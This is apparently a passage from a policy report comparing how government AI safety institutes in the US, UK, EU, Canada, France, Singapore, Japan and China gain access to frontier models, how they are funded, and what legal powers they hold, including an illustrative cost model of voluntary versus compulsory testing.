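CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With UK AISI, it has also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of a third, Kimi K3. The Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models for security flaws and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. An American hospital can therefore read official findings about Chinese models, but CAISI keeps most of its findings on American models private. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies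 use the evaluations when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

### The United Kingdom

Britain funds its AI institute much better than the United States does. UK AISI gets roughly $80 million a year, or more than a dollar per resident, while CAISI gets $10 million, or about three cents per resident. The gap in total effort is smaller because the NSA and the Energy Department pay for some American testing from their own budgets.

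In Britain, AISI studies emergent behaviour and agents, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research works on security.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make developers submit models, so it depends on their goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The White House changed course in October and now lets American developers cooperate, but it does not require them to.

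Britain has tried to make up for this weakness through diplomacy. It coordinates the international network of institutes and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda during its G20 presidency. An international agreement could eventually give AISI more secure access than private arrangements do, but only if the United States joined it.

### The European Union

The EU contrasts most clearly with systems that rely on voluntary access, because the European Commission has had compulsory powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. A developer can refuse a request for a model from AISI or CAISI without breaking any rule, but may face legal consequences for refusing a lawful demand from the Commission.

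How much this matters depends on whether companies expect the Commission to use its powers. Suppose a developer expects an official examination to cost it $2 million in staff time and delay, with a 10% chance of a finding that would cost it another $50 million in sales. The expected cost is $7 million, so under a voluntary arrangement the developer will cooperate only if the institute's advice and goodwill are worth more than that.

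Suppose that refusing carries a penalty of $20 million. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator will impose it, refusing has an expected cost of $6 million and is still cheaper than cooperating. At 50%, the expected cost rises to $10 million and cooperating is cheaper. These figures are invented, but they show why the Commission's first few cases matter so much. In December 2026 the powers were four months old, too new to judge how developers will respond in the long run.

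Compulsion may also make developers less forthcoming. The Commission's AI Office already takes part in the network's joint tests, so it may deal with a company both as a research partner and as a regulator. The Commission could reduce this reluctance by using separate staff for joint research and for enforcement.

The EU would need to separately fund the kind of open-ended research Kraprayoon proposes, because a right to examine models does not come with money for it.

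### Canada and France

In November 2026 Canada and France joined Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong.

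This gives the six governments more than a private arrangement between one company and one institute would, because other signatories can see when a company breaks a public promise. But it is not clear how anyone will enforce the pledges. "Some" independent testing could mean a month with an unreleased model or two days with a public one. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

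The Canadian and French institutes have also published advice on evaluation, which AISI summarises. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about a test's purpose and how they ran it, and withhold only sensitive details, such as questions about weapons or the exact wording of a successful attack. A hospital could then see that an institute had tested an agent with hostile emails, how many it used and how often the agent obeyed them, without getting instructions for hijacking it.

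Like every small institute, France's INESIA has to decide what to test first. It recommends starting from the decision that the results will inform. Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether hospitals' AI agents may change suppliers' payment details. An evaluator with 20 working days could spend three of them on a quick hijacking test. If the agent resists every attack, the evaluator can try harder ones. If half the attacks succeed, the ministry already has its answer, and the evaluator can use the other 17 days for something else. An institute with a tenth of AISI's staff could still be useful if it chose its questions this way.

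France also benefits from the Commission's powers, which apply throughout the EU. Canada has only the pledges and whatever its institute can negotiate.

### Singapore and Japan

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has concentrated on testing AI systems as people use them. It advises testers to choose the relevant risks, build realistic test environments, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. It also recommends combining fixed rules, language models and human judges to mark the tests. For a hospital's purchasing agent, this means testing the agent together with its inventory database and approval limits.

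This work needs little early access to new models, because an institute can test a finished system after its release with the help of the business that uses it. That makes it a sensible speciality for a country that cannot count on seeing models first, though it comes too late for risks that arise before release.

Through the network, Japan's institute can help write common methods and compare its results with those of nine other members. But it does not automatically get access to models that other members receive, such as any that OpenAI gives AISI under a private agreement.

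### China

China is outside both the network and the Paris call, so foreign governments have no shared guidance or public pledge to draw on when discussing Chinese developers' tests. However, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many models, so foreign institutes can run their own copies, study their internals and repeat experiments as often as they like.

Testing institutes get open weights only on release, when everyone else does. If an institute then finds a dangerous ability, it can warn the public, but it is too late to ask the developer to fix the model before release, and nobody can recall the copies. Test results on Chinese models are also politically useful to a government that regards China as a rival. CAISI's findings on these models will be more convincing abroad if it publishes enough of its methods for others to repeat the tests, or works with a partner,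 as it did on Kimi K3.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is represented both by its own institute and through the EU.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected a focus on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the renaming as part of a wider trend,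 which had already reached the British and American institutes.

The new name describes fairly well what the members can agree on. As a group, they can choose methods, run tests and publish guidance, but they cannot order a developer to provide a model or stop a release, and their guidance does not bind them.

Suppose institutes in Japan and Canada test the same agent for hijacking, and one reports an attack success rate of 4% while the other reports 12%. They can find out whether the difference is real by agreeing on the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rules. If both then arrive at 5%, the network has served its purpose of making their results comparable. Each government still has to decide whether 5% is acceptable for an agent that pays a hospital's bills, and they may well disagree.

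Members that already have a draft have a good deal of influence over these methods. CAISI, the American institute, hosted the San Diego meeting and reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including a draft guide to automated evaluations that it had just released for comment. The network's first guidance builds on that guide, so CAISI, though poorly funded, now influences tests in countries that spend more.

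### Where the developers are

These differences may arise because governments adapt to where frontier developers are based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so the US government can get much of what it wants by asking and needs legislation less. Governments elsewhere need legal powers to make these foreign companies cooperate.

The United States and the EU fit this explanation, but Britain and Canada do not. Britain's AISI depends heavily on American companies but cannot demand access to their models. Canada has its own developer, Cohere, but also needs access to American models and relies on pledges. The Paris call does not fit neatly either. France and Canada are home to two of the companies that signed, but Norway and Bahrain are not known for frontier developers.

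Where AI companies are based explains governments' bargaining power much better than it explains their laws. In 2026 the White House took two steps that no other government could have taken with these companies. In June it used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model. In September it only made a request, but that was enough to put AISI's access in doubt.

American export controls could limit even the Commission's new powers. A developer facing conflicting demands from Washington and Brussels would probably keep its model out of Europe. That would be expensive for a company that earned a fifth of its revenue there, giving it a strong reason to ask Washington for an exception. A company that earned 3% of its revenue in Britain would have much less reason to ask for one on AISI's behalf.

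The United States has the most AI developers but gives its institute an eighth as much funding as Britain gives its own. One possible reason is that American officials can also learn about new models through intelligence agencies and direct contact with the companies. Britain has fewer such channels, so a strong institute is more useful to it.

### Security, industry or consumers

Another explanation is that a country's arrangements follow from what its government thinks AI policy is mainly for. The United States is a useful test because its developers stayed in the same place while the government's priorities changed. The 2023 plan emphasised rights and public benefit, the 2025 Action Plan emphasised economic competition, and the 2026 strategy emphasised national security.

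These changes shifted the government's research priorities away from fairness and toward military uses and Chinese models. President Trump also rescinded the order that required companies to share safety details with the government. NIST's testing agreements with developers were voluntary under President Biden and remain voluntary under Trump, so treating AI as a security matter has not yet given the American institute a right of access.

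Britain's institute also gained no legal powers when its name changed to emphasise security. Exposure to attack does not explain who has such powers either. The Straits Times reports that AI-assisted cyberattacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Of the three, only the Commission can compel a developer to cooperate.

Singapore's tests for fraud and data leaks fit a concern for consumers and ordinary businesses, and the EU's decision to regulate models sold in its market may fit it too. That concern also covers harms that a security agency might ignore, such as an agent charging the wrong card. But Singapore's choice may reflect access more than philosophy, since finished systems are the easiest for it to test.

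An AI body's parent organisation may predict its legal powers better than either explanation does. The Commission already enforced rules against large companies in other fields, so it had experience, lawyers and a legal system to build on. NIST and Britain's science department mostly do or fund research. There are too few cases to be sure, and they influence one another, but the pattern is relevant to Kraprayoon's proposal. DARPA and NSF, which would lead his consortium, fund research and do not regulate AI companies, so they would have to negotiate access to every model.
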